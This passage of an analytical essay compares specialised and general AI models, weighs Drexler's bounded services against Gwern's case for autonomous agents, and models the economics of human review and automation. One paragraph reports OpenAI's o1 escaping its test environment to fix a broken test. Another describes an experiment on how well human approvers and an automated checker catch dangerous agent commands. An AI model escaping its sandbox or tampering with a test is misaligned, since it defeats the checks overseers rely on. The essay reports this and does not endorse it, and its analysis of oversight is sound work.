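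Specialisation still lets a much smaller model compete. Wizwand's leaderboard *Proof writing on IMO-ProofBench* lists QED-Nano, a proof-writing model with only 4 billion parameters. It scores 56.9, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 58.7, when it uses a hand-made procedure for combining its attempts. Its score falls to 40 without the procedure, slightly below that of a general model thirty times its size.

### Protein structures and driving

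General models have not taken over every field. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind trained from scratch on the public archive of known protein structures, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In an international blind test in 2020, its predictions were close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements for most of the proteins. Biologists still use AlphaFold and its successors for this work. A general assistant can run AlphaFold and explain the result, but training on text about proteins does not prepare it well to calculate the positions of thousands of atoms itself.

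Driverless taxis also depend on specialised systems. The software has to combine data from cameras, radar and laser sensors, and react within a fraction of a second using a computer inside the car. In 2024 the driverless-car company Waymo published a research model called EMMA, which adapted Gemini to plan a car's path from camera images. It planned well, but it couldn't use laser or radar data and needed too much computation for a car. No company tests an unmodified chatbot on public roads, so the evidence comes from what companies choose to deploy, which is weaker than a direct comparison.

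Both jobs involve data very unlike the text and pictures that general models mostly learn from, and driving also has a strict time limit. These obstacles may not be permanent. EMMA suggests that future driving systems may begin as general models, even if the version in the car only drives.

### High-volume business tasks

Most businesses have more ordinary needs, such as sorting messages or checking forms, and small fine-tuned models are at their best on these. For example, the language-tutoring company Preply wanted to track which points of grammar each learner got right or wrong in recorded lessons. Its first version used GPT-5.4 with 3,810 tokens of instructions and was too expensive to offer to everyone. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes the replacement, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters,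 fine-tuned on examples labelled by GPT-5.4. It needs only 375 tokens of instructions.

They tested the systems on 2,977 learner sentences that human annotators had labelled. An answer counted as right only if it identified the right point of grammar, marked the exact words and judged correctly whether the learner had made a mistake. Precision is the share of a system's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the annotators' labels that it found.

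| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with instructions | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions | 75% | 72% |
| Small model, fine-tuned on GPT-5.4's original labels | 53% | 41% |
| Small model, fine-tuned on corrected and extended labels | 83% | 81% |

The final system beat both general models and cost about a sixteenth as much to run as GPT-5.4. A system that only copied GPT-5.4 (third row) did worse than GPT-5.4 itself. To improve the labels, the researchers flagged likely errors with a grammar program and hand-written rules, had GPT-5.4 review its work using those clues, and rejected labels that broke the format. They also generated extra examples of rare mistakes. The specialised system therefore relied on a general base model, a general teacher model and a good deal of manual preparation.

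Preply's test also favours a model that has learned Preply's own conventions, since a general model gets them only from its instructions. The advantage is fair, because Preply needs its conventions followed, but it doesn't mean the small model is better at grammar. When human reviewers checked the explanations written for learners, the small model and GPT-5.4 did about equally well.

Specialised models also do well on standard tests. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on classifying film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia categories. The small fine-tuned models were about as accurate or better, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost. But they were fine-tuned on between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled examples, which few companies have when they start a new task.

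Labelling data to train a specialised model can cost more than using a general one. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), from work at Walmart, a fine-tuned model sorted survey answers with an F1 of 96, against 79 for GPT-3.5. The researchers estimated that human labelling cost about $11,000, while GPT-3.5 could sort 10,000 answers for $16, or nearly 7 million for $11,000. A newer general model would probably score higher than GPT-3.5. Preply's method removes much of the expense by having a general model do most of the labelling.

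### Specialists with a trillion parameters

Specialised models can be large. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large amount of code, then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming jobs in the same software environment that customers use.

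Data Phoenix's *Cursor launches Composer 2, a model more capable, cheaper and faster* reports that Cursor's specialised model scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. That put it ahead of one leading general model, Claude Opus 4.6 (58.0), but well behind another, GPT-5.4 (75.1). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, came third on a coding index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis and second on cost per task. Cursor built both versions on the same Kimi model, so the improvement came from further training.

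Small differences on such tests mean little. Cursor's researchers note that on one popular test, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 only 74.9%. Public tests draw on published software, and some models have memorised the answers. Cursor's alternative test uses jobs from its own engineers, with vaguer instructions and far more code to change. This test is more realistic, but it also resembles the jobs Cursor trained its model to do.

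### The case for small models inside agents

An agent may call a language model hundreds of times during one job. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak of Nvidia and colleagues, argues that small models should handle most of these calls. It defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

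They argue that an agent's software usually divides a job into steps, and that in most steps the model has only a narrow task, such as choosing a program and filling in its settings in a fixed format. A large model's other abilities are wasted on these steps and can cause trouble, because a model that can produce many formats sometimes uses the wrong one. Fine-tuning a small model to use one format takes a few hours on a graphics chip. The agent's records supply the training examples, since they contain each question sent to the large model and its answer. The large model would remain available for conversation and difficult reasoning.

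Belcak and colleagues estimated that running a model of 7 billion parameters costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one of 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could take over 40–70% of the calls in three open-source agents. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new AI chip, repeats that second estimate and adds a more recent result, in which a model of 8 billion parameters, trained to choose among more than ten thousand software tools, outperformed one of 402 billion on a standard test.

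These examples show that replacement can work for single steps. But the 40–70% figure is a judgement about which calls look simple, and nobody replaced them all and measured how well the agents then worked. Nvidia also has an interest, though not an obvious one. It sells chips that run both large and small models, and some of the evidence comes from scores for its own small models.

Critics reply that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, which helps even with narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues accept that scale improves general understanding but think a fine-tuned model doesn't need most of it. Preply's results support them where a task is fixed and examples are plentiful. An unusual request in the middle of a long job is more likely to need a larger model's general understanding.

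Mistakes can also cost more than the model does. Suppose the large model costs C₁ per request and makes errors at rate e₁, while the small one costs C₂ and makes errors at the higher rate e₂. The large model is the better choice when each error costs more than

(C₁ − C₂) / (e₂ − e₁).

If a large model costs 1 cent per task and errs 4% of the time, and a small one costs a tenth of a cent and errs 5% of the time, the large model is cheaper overall when a mistake costs more than 90 cents. That makes it the better choice for paying suppliers, but not for recommending films, where a mistake costs less.

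Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared large models with cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one if its confidence is low. On hard mathematics questions, the large model alone was usually the better choice once a mistake cost as little as 10 cents. By comparison, they put the average cost of an error in medical diagnosis at about $333. One cascade remained the better choice until mistakes cost $10,000, because its first model gave a much better indication of when it was likely to be wrong. A business may therefore gain more from a small model that flags its likely errors than from one that is slightly more accurate.

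### Transfer and interference

A general model uses one set of parameters for everything, so training on one task can affect its performance on another. For each task, the gradient is a list of numbers showing how much the error would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Call the gradients for tasks A and B g_A and g_B. If the training program takes a small step of size η to reduce the error on A, the error on B changes by approximately

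−η (g_A · g_B).

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the total is positive, practice on A also improves B, which researchers call transfer, and if it is negative, B gets worse, which they call interference.

Transfer helps a general model most where the tasks share underlying skills. OpenAI found that o3 fixed 22.8 percentage points more of the faults in real software than o1 did, without any procedure designed for contests. Specialised models benefit too, because they inherit general skill from the model they start with. Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned a large Nemotron model once on about 478,000 solutions. They fine-tuned a small one three times on 1.2 million and then used reinforcement learning, but the large one still performed slightly better.

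A better base model matters even at very small sizes. Celikik and colleagues also fine-tuned an older Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, using the same settings as for the newer 0.8 billion one. On their harder test, the older model's output was unreadable in 57% of cases, compared with 0.03% for the newer model. The older model was also smaller, so either its age or its size could explain the difference.

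Interference is worst when a model has too few parameters for everything it must learn. Translation systems, for example, improve at first when trained on extra languages, but if the model stays the same size, adding more eventually makes them worse in every language. Developers can make the model larger, which costs more to run, or use only some of the parameters for each token, as Moonshot did with Kimi.

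The developer of a specialised model can sacrifice its other abilities, which is how a model with fewer than a billion parameters can beat a far larger one at a single job.

### Routing and the questions that every model gets wrong

A company that can't decide between models might use several and route each request to the one most likely to get it right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how much this could gain, using 67 models from 21 providers. The limit is simple. If every model gets the same question wrong, no choice among their answers can be right. Let β be the share of questions on which this happens. No router can then be correct more than 1 − β of the time, and the most it can add to the best single model is

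(share of questions the best model gets wrong) − β.

On a set of 330 competition mathematics questions, the best single model got 16.4% wrong, and all 67 models got the same 5.2% wrong. A router that always sent each question to a model that could answer it, where one existed, would therefore raise accuracy from 83.6% to 94.8%. That 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

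Companies often measure how frequently pairs of models make the same mistakes instead, but β cannot be calculated from these rates. Suppose three models each get half of the questions wrong, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. In one case, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and a different pair fails on each of the other three quarters. A perfect router would never fail, because at least one model is always right. In another case, all three fail on one quarter, and a different single model fails on each of the others. A perfect router would then be right only 75% of the time, even though the error rates for each model and each pair are the same.

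Real routers fell far short of even the limited gain available. Chen tested four of them on a smaller group of 15 models and easier questions. The best router raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and two did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, read each question and a description of every model's strengths, but chose the same model every time. When the leading models disagreed, the wording of a question gave little clue about which would succeed.

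On every multiple-choice science question, at least one model in the group was right. When Chen removed the choices and asked for written answers, all of the models failed on 10 of 79 questions. Lucky guesses account for part of the apparent variety among models on multiple-choice tests. Most business requests are open-ended, so multiple-choice results will make routing look more promising than it is.

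Chen's models were all general chat models, which learn from similar text and tend to fail at the same things. Specialists could lower β if they succeed where general models fail, and many of their tasks are easy to recognise, so a simple router could send a chain of amino acids to AlphaFold. Routing can also save money even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Chen found that a cascade from the cheap GPT-5-nano to the expensive Claude Opus 4.8 was about 11 percentage points more accurate than dividing questions between them at random for the same cost.

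### Testing the bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, looks back on seventy years of AI research. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech and vision into their programs. This helped at first, but methods that made good use of growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, later overtook those programs. Sutton was writing about general methods, which can produce very narrow systems. AlphaFold, for example, learns from data much as a language model does, but it does only one job. The essay therefore doesn't show that general models will replace specialised ones, though people often cite it as a reason to expect this.

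The move from o1-ioi to o3 fits Sutton's essay well, since o3 learned for itself some of what OpenAI's engineers had designed by hand. Nvidia's later success with hand-made procedures is at most a weak counterexample, because most of its procedure uses more computation for search, which Sutton expected to keep working. Ficek and colleagues also left more to the model, giving it the whole problem and letting it decide which parts to attempt, whereas OpenAI's engineers had split every problem into subtasks.

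BloombergGPT's loss to general models is less informative, because they all learned from text and probably differed mainly in scale. AlphaFold is mixed evidence. The 2020 version succeeded partly because its design reflected what scientists knew about geometry and evolution, but DeepMind simplified some of those parts of the design in the 2024 version.

Preply's system is the hardest case to reconcile with Sutton's essay. The hand-written grammar rules were part of a process that nearly doubled the small model's recall, and the general models did not catch up despite being larger. A supporter of Sutton could answer that the rules only corrected GPT-5.4's mistakes and that a better teacher model would not need them. Preply could test this by repeating the experiment with labels from a newer model. If that model's uncorrected labels worked about as well as the corrected ones, the rules would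 have been a temporary aid of the kind Sutton described.

Sutton did not say how soon general models would overtake specialised ones, but a company deciding whether to build a specialist needs an estimate. GPT-4 was already available when Bloomberg announced its model. OpenAI's contest specialist kept its lead for about five months, and DeepMind's formal mathematics systems kept theirs for a year. Small text classifiers, by contrast, were beating much larger general models in 2023 and still were in 2026. A specialist for hard reasoning therefore has to earn back its cost quickly, while one that sorts a company's messages may have several years, if the task stays the same and the general model's price does not fall too far.

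## Do customers need autonomous agents, or are tools and bounded services enough?

How much of a task customers hand over to AI depends on more than how accurately it does the task. Drexler argued in 2019 that businesses could get everything they wanted from AI by giving it limited tasks. Gwern argues that competition will push them to hand over far more, and to remove the people who check the results. We can now test parts of both arguments against evidence of how customers used agents in 2025 and 2026.

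### Drexler's case for services

Drexler was answering a common belief that the search for useful AI must end in an "AGI agent", by which he meant a single system that improves itself, becomes able to do almost anything and pursues goals in the world. Such an agent is much more than a system with broad abilities. People who held this belief argued that self-improving AI might turn into such an agent whether or not anyone wanted one, or that the agent might be so valuable that nobody could resist building it.

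Drexler's reply to the second reason is an argument about demand:

1. Customers value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. They care about the quality and reliability of the service and how hard it is to get.
2. No single service needs every ability. A system that drives cars does not have to prove theorems.
3. Customers will keep asking for new services, so the industry needs a general ability to create them.
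4. That ability can itself be a set of services, in which AI systems help to define a new product, design it, test it, release it and improve it from users' feedback.

Drexler argues that once these development services exist, customers can get whatever a self-directed AGI could offer without the difficulty and danger of building one. He similarly answers the first reason by arguing that AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, because the systems that do the research can be separate from the resulting products. He also sees engineering advantages in separate parts. A company can test a part on its own, reuse it elsewhere, and have one system check another's proposals for faults.

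Drexler's report left plenty of room for agents, although Gwern's reading list summarises it as an argument that narrow tool AI will win economically. Drexler expected companies to sell agents with bounded tasks, and he called agent services that are both intelligent and general "surely useful". He also wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. Services able to build almost any AI system could also build a dangerous one, and he thought somebody probably would unless others actively prevented it. He claimed only that economic and military competition gave nobody a good practical reason to build one.

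Drexler's position is hard to refute because he counts any agent with a limited task as a service, including one that books a trip or spends a night rewriting software. Customers would contradict him only if they preferred a system because it set its own goals or redesigned itself.

Drexler also expected people to hand over "tactical" decisions, such as steering a missile or timing a trade, because a slow decision there can mean losing. Strategic decisions usually allow more time and have more at stake, and people often disagree about what would count as a good result. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader can use its ability without giving up the choice. Even a very fast response can follow a plan that people made slowly. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop but allows for immediate retaliation.

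A leader who chooses from a list of options depends on the person or AI system that drew it up. Drexler recognised part of this problem, warning that competition might favour systems that give appealing advice rather than good advice.

### Gwern's argument from speed

Gwern starts from the premise that customers want results. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a means of getting there. If a system can produce the result itself, relying on a person to act on its answer is a disadvantage that matters more as the system gets faster.

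Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why. Let h be the share of a job's original time that goes on human review, and suppose AI does the rest k times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

If a job takes an hour, including 12 minutes of review, then h = 0.2. If AI does the other 48 minutes of work ten times faster (k = 10), that work takes 4.8 minutes and the whole job takes 16.8 minutes, which is about 3.6 times faster. However large k is, the job can't get more than 5 times faster, because the review still takes 12 minutes.

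| Share of the original time a person still spends | AI 2 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| None | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Automating the review as well makes the job faster by a factor of 1 + h(k − 1), which is the last row divided by the first. Removing the reviewer makes the job 1.2 times faster when the AI is only twice as fast, and almost 21 times faster when the AI is a hundred times as fast. A company could reasonably keep its reviewers for years and then find that they account for nearly all of the delay, even though their work hasn't changed.

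The middle row shows a compromise that Gwern tends to pass over. If a person spends three minutes approving a plan and glancing at the result, rather than 12 minutes checking every step, AI that is ten times faster still makes the whole job 6.9 times faster. A bounded agent can therefore provide much of the gain while a person keeps some control, although the person's three minutes limit the speedup more as the AI gets faster.

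Amdahl's law also limits the speed of each job rather than a firm's total output. A reviewer who needs 12 minutes per job can clear five jobs an hour by moving from one agent's work to the next, and a firm that wants ten can employ two reviewers. The firm pays more in wages, but it can keep raising output by adding reviewers. More reviewers wouldn't help a trading firm, because the price moves before anyone can review the trade.

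Most business tasks are less urgent than trading. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial. Among those who answered a question about speed, 66% could accept waiting minutes or longer for a response. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, for example by preparing insurance approval requests for clinicians, and only five needed immediate responses.

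Gwern adds that human involvement may eventually make results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mainly chose among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

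Chess has exact rules and clear results, so anyone can tell when the human has become the weaker partner, but a company that asks an agent to negotiate with a supplier may not find out for months whether its reviewers were helping. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### When review is worth the delay

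Whether a firm should keep its reviewers depends on the mistakes they prevent. Let p be the share of jobs in which the AI makes a serious mistake, q the share of those mistakes that a reviewer catches, L the loss from each one, and c the cost of a review, including any cost of delay. Review pays when

p · q · L > c.

Suppose the 12-minute review costs $12, the AI makes a serious mistake in 2% of jobs, and the reviewer catches 60% of those mistakes. Review pays for itself if a mistake costs more than $1,000, which would justify checking large payments but not newsletter drafts. If the AI improves until only 0.2% of jobs go wrong, the threshold rises to $10,000. Better AI therefore strengthens Gwern's case for any fixed job. But customers also give better AI bigger jobs, which raises the cost of a mistake, so review may move to more important work instead of disappearing.

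The reviewer's attention matters as much as the AI's reliability. If the AI has the original 2% error rate and a bored reviewer catches only 10% of its mistakes, a $12 review is worth the money only if each mistake costs more than $6,000.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured q for one kind of review. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask users by default to approve each command. The researchers had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while an automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

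The testers caught only six commands that the checker had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone, but would have interrupted people all day.

Anthropic ran this experiment to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so real programmers may be more careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Neither result is much evidence about slower kinds of review, such as reading a plan or testing a finished program. Both suggest that approving every step is a poor safeguard, which removes one of the main reasons for putting up with the delay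 it causes.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's second argument is about ability rather than speed. A system that can choose what to do can also choose how to learn. It can decide which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a question, which examples to study and which experiment to try next.

One of Gwern's examples is a robot arm. A recording of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system that only studied the recording would learn little about gripping. A system that controls the arm can try its best guess, see the result and improve the guess. Another example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves of human players and then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

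Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it leaves out the damage an agent may do while learning.

Many of the actions on Gwern's list take place inside the model or during its training, so they can make a model more capable without giving the finished product any freedom. AlphaGo chose its own moves in training, but it still only plays Go. A customer can use o3, which also learned by trial and error, just to answer questions in a chat window. GPT-3 gained a great deal of ability from predicting fixed text, without taking any actions. Gwern's second argument is therefore a good guide to how developers train strong models, but a weaker guide to how much freedom customers give them.

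A model that can search the web or run a calculation will often give better advice than one that can't, but giving a model that access is very different from letting it spend the company's money.

However, training and use may not be cleanly separate. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that models trained to be more effective also tend to behave more like agents, whatever their developers intend. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The website exists to warn people about advanced AI, and a few cases cannot show how common such behaviour is. But they support Tallinn's old point that it takes little to turn a strong tool into an agent. A developer that has trained a model to solve long problems by trial and error has already done most of the work of building an agent, so even modest demand makes one worth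 selling.

### Jobs that do not divide

Drexler's services have to work together on large jobs, and Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that they could do so efficiently. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler over several months, argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

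Ngo used writing his own comments as an example. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on broad background knowledge and kept changing as the text developed. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay.

He objected only to parts that people specify. He thought an AI system might well develop its own internal divisions, but that people are not clever enough to design the best ones, as the success of end-to-end training had already suggested. Drexler's safety argument depends on each service having a known task. Ngo remarked that if any component that does useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be one.

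Ngo also asked what would coordinate the services. A system that assigns work to hundreds of others needs broad knowledge and must follow plans over long periods, so it starts to look like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the coordinator could also consist of bounded services. They would then still disagree about how well such a divided system could compete.

Large language models have settled part of this debate in Ngo's favour. A single model can now read the sources, form a view of them and write the essay, and Barnett's point about the shared cost of training gives developers a reason to build models that way. Products are still made of parts, but these are often general models with different roles. Pan and colleagues found that 59% of the agents in their survey used more than one model. The teams they interviewed did this to save money on simple steps,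 to add speech, or to keep an old model running because a newer one had broken a working product. A few teams paired a general model with a specialist chemistry model, much as Drexler had imagined.

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler revisited his report. He thought its general picture still fitted well, since companies were using language models to provide many separate services, but he accepted that the technology was very different from what he had expected. In 2019 he had argued that packing every ability into one agent would add needless complexity. He wrote that language models had shown that one system could do many things, which weakened his argument considerably but did not defeat it. He also took them as evidence that general agents would be easier to build than he had thought.

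He still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to a group of task-focused ones with the same abilities, though he thought developers would probably build such agents anyway. He also expected the services people use directly to become practically equivalent to general agents, but with an internal structure that made them easier to monitor and correct. Customers would find it hard to tell such a service from the product Gwern predicted.

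### How long agents work alone

In 2025 most business agents worked under close human supervision. Pan and colleagues, who collected their data between April and November, found that 68% of the agents in use or on trial took at most ten steps before a person intervened. For 74%, the builders relied mainly on people to judge the quality of the work. More than nine in ten served human users rather than other software. Reliability was the teams' biggest problem, so they often accepted less capable agents in exchange for more control.

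However, of the same builders who had compared an agent with ordinary software or human workers for the same job, 83% preferred the agent. Pan and colleagues spoke only to people who had got an agent as far as a trial, and found many of them through their own professional networks, so that figure is weak evidence about companies that tried agents and gave up.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works in actual use before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat as new users arrived.

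The rise was gradual and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that it came partly from users learning to trust the agent and giving it harder work. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more freedom than people were giving them. It cited an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a roughly 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is loose because METR measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the model runs, and mistakes in its tests have no real consequences.

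These figures also predate the biggest changes of 2026, including OpenAI's launch of dots, which can work overnight. They are better evidence of how trust grows than of how long agents run today.

### Which decisions users keep

As people used Claude Code more, they shifted from approving each step in advance to watching it work and stepping in. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

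Across the agents that other companies run on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving hundreds of steps is impractical because waiting for a person each time would limit how much time the agent saves. But Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which gave users back some of the control they had given up.

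By the summer of 2026, users were approving single steps almost automatically. Anthropic reported that they accepted 97% of requests to run a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. When Claude Code presented a plan, however, users rejected it 39% of the time. They let the agent choose its commands but disputed what to build and how, which is Drexler's division between tactical and strategic decisions on a very small scale.

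In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated checker the default for individual and small-team subscribers. It blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own environment, and hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. Because of the new default, later figures for users who approve everything will include many who never opened the settings, whereas users who did so in 2025 had chosen to.

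Programming is unusually well suited to autonomous agents because a programmer can test the result and undo most mistakes. It accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February data. Only 0.8% of the actions in the data appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and could not see every check its customers carried out.

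### Where firms keep human sign-off

Surveys of larger companies show a similar move away from supervising every step. In the third quarter of 2025, 42% of firms surveyed by the consultancy KPMG (2025) had a person check an agent's output without overseeing each action, up from 25% a quarter earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, the figure was 52%, which made this the most common way of managing the risk of agents over the following six to twelve months (KPMG, 2026).

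Companies have been stricter about sensitive and high-risk work. At the end of 2025, 60% of the firms in KPMG's survey did not let agents use sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half kept people in high-risk workflows. In another KPMG survey, 49% had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide alone, and Cybersecurity Dive reports a similar figure, 43%, from a third. This roughly matches the review formula, since firms are keeping people where L is large. Some of these limits reflect the law rather than the firms' own judgement.

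Trust in agents has not risen steadily. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys of companies that already use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of them either let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. A fall that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, but it doesn't show that companies are quickly removing human reviewers.

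Other surveys found both wide use of agents and unease about them. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a poll of 1,100 technology workers by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. Their use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most of their organisations still limited what agents could do alone, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers had AI that could act on its own. Many firms seem to have granted autonomy before working out how to supervise it. This could be because competition was pushing them to move faster than they would like, or because they underestimated how much work supervision would take.

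### Whose predictions held

Gwern was right that people would not keep approving every step an agent takes. Approval is disappearing first where steps are fast, numerous and easy to undo. Human approvers also turned out to be even less useful than the argument from speed assumed. The broader prediction, that customers would systematically prefer agents to tools, has held up less well. In early 2026 ChatGPT had hundreds of times as many weekly users as OpenAI's programming agent, and many people still want an explanation or a draft they can use as they like.

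Drexler was right that customers would buy agents for bounded jobs and decide for themselves what those jobs should be. Claude Code and dots both work towards aims that a customer has set. Drexler was wrong about what would be inside the products, and Ngo's doubts about dividing up the work were better founded. The most commercially successful agents rely on general models that can keep track of a whole job, while the separate specialists Drexler expected mostly do supporting tasks.

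For most firms, the useful product has been an agent that carries out a plan on its own, with people involved in making the plan and checking the result. A tool that only gives advice would save much less, and a fully independent agent would add little while mistakes remain expensive. High-frequency trading is an exception, and other work may become one as AI gets faster and the human steps take up a larger share of the total time.

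Drexler's prediction that senior people will keep strategic control has not yet been tested as hard. Ngo expected the pressure to reach them too, once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI system's advice and shareholders began to question whether the salary was justified. In the surveys, executives reported how closely they supervise agents, but not how often they overrule AI advice about the company's direction, or whether the company does better when they do.

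## How much output would an economy give up without general, autonomous AI?

Some economists expect AI to add about 1% to national output over ten years, while in other economists' models output eventually becomes infinite. Much of the disagreement comes from what they assume about the tasks that AI cannot do.

### Why the last tasks can matter most

Imagine an economy that needs a fixed amount of 100 different tasks for every unit of output, each taking the same amount of labour. At first, people do everything. AI then takes over a share s of the tasks at no cost, and the workers who used to do them move to the rest. Those tasks now have more workers, and output rises by a factor of

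1 / (1 − s).

Output doubles when AI does 50% of the tasks. It reaches 10 times the original level at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Automating the first 90% of tasks therefore adds nine times the original output, and automating the next 9% adds another 90 times. Once AI does every task, the economy is limited by something other than the number of workers, such as energy or computer chips.

A small difference in coverage can therefore have a large effect on output. If specialised systems could do 90 of the 100 tasks and a general system could do 99, the economy with the general system would produce ten times as much.

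Most of the assumptions behind this calculation make the gain too large. AI uses costly computing power, a displaced translator may be a poor electrician, and factories and power stations would have to expand too. People would also have to want much more of every product. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of lawyers who automate 90% of their work. They might fill their days with the other 10%, or there might be less legal work for them. If clients wanted twice as much legal work as before, a fifth of the lawyers could do it all, and the rest would have to find other work.

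If displaced workers could not move to the remaining tasks at all, output would stay the same, because no more of those tasks would get done than before.

In practice, tasks can often replace one another to some extent. A hospital with unlimited free scans, for example, might manage with fewer physical examinations. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when tasks are needed in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if some tasks become free and unlimited while all other workers and machines stay where they are. If s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

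(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

If people initially did all the tasks and can move freely, the gain is larger by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The last two columns below use Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 for σ.

| Share of tasks that become free | Fixed proportions, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
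| 95% | 20 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Flexibility raises the gain because the economy can partly make up for scarce human work by using more free automated work. If σ were 1 or more, a free and unlimited supply of even one task would make output infinite, with no need to automate the rest.

The history of computing suggests that σ is below 1 for the economy as a whole. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people with a desktop computer have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

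### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, directly estimates what an economy would lose by doing without AI agents. It compares two imagined futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that help people but never replace them. In Agent World, AI becomes AGI, works without supervision and can copy itself.

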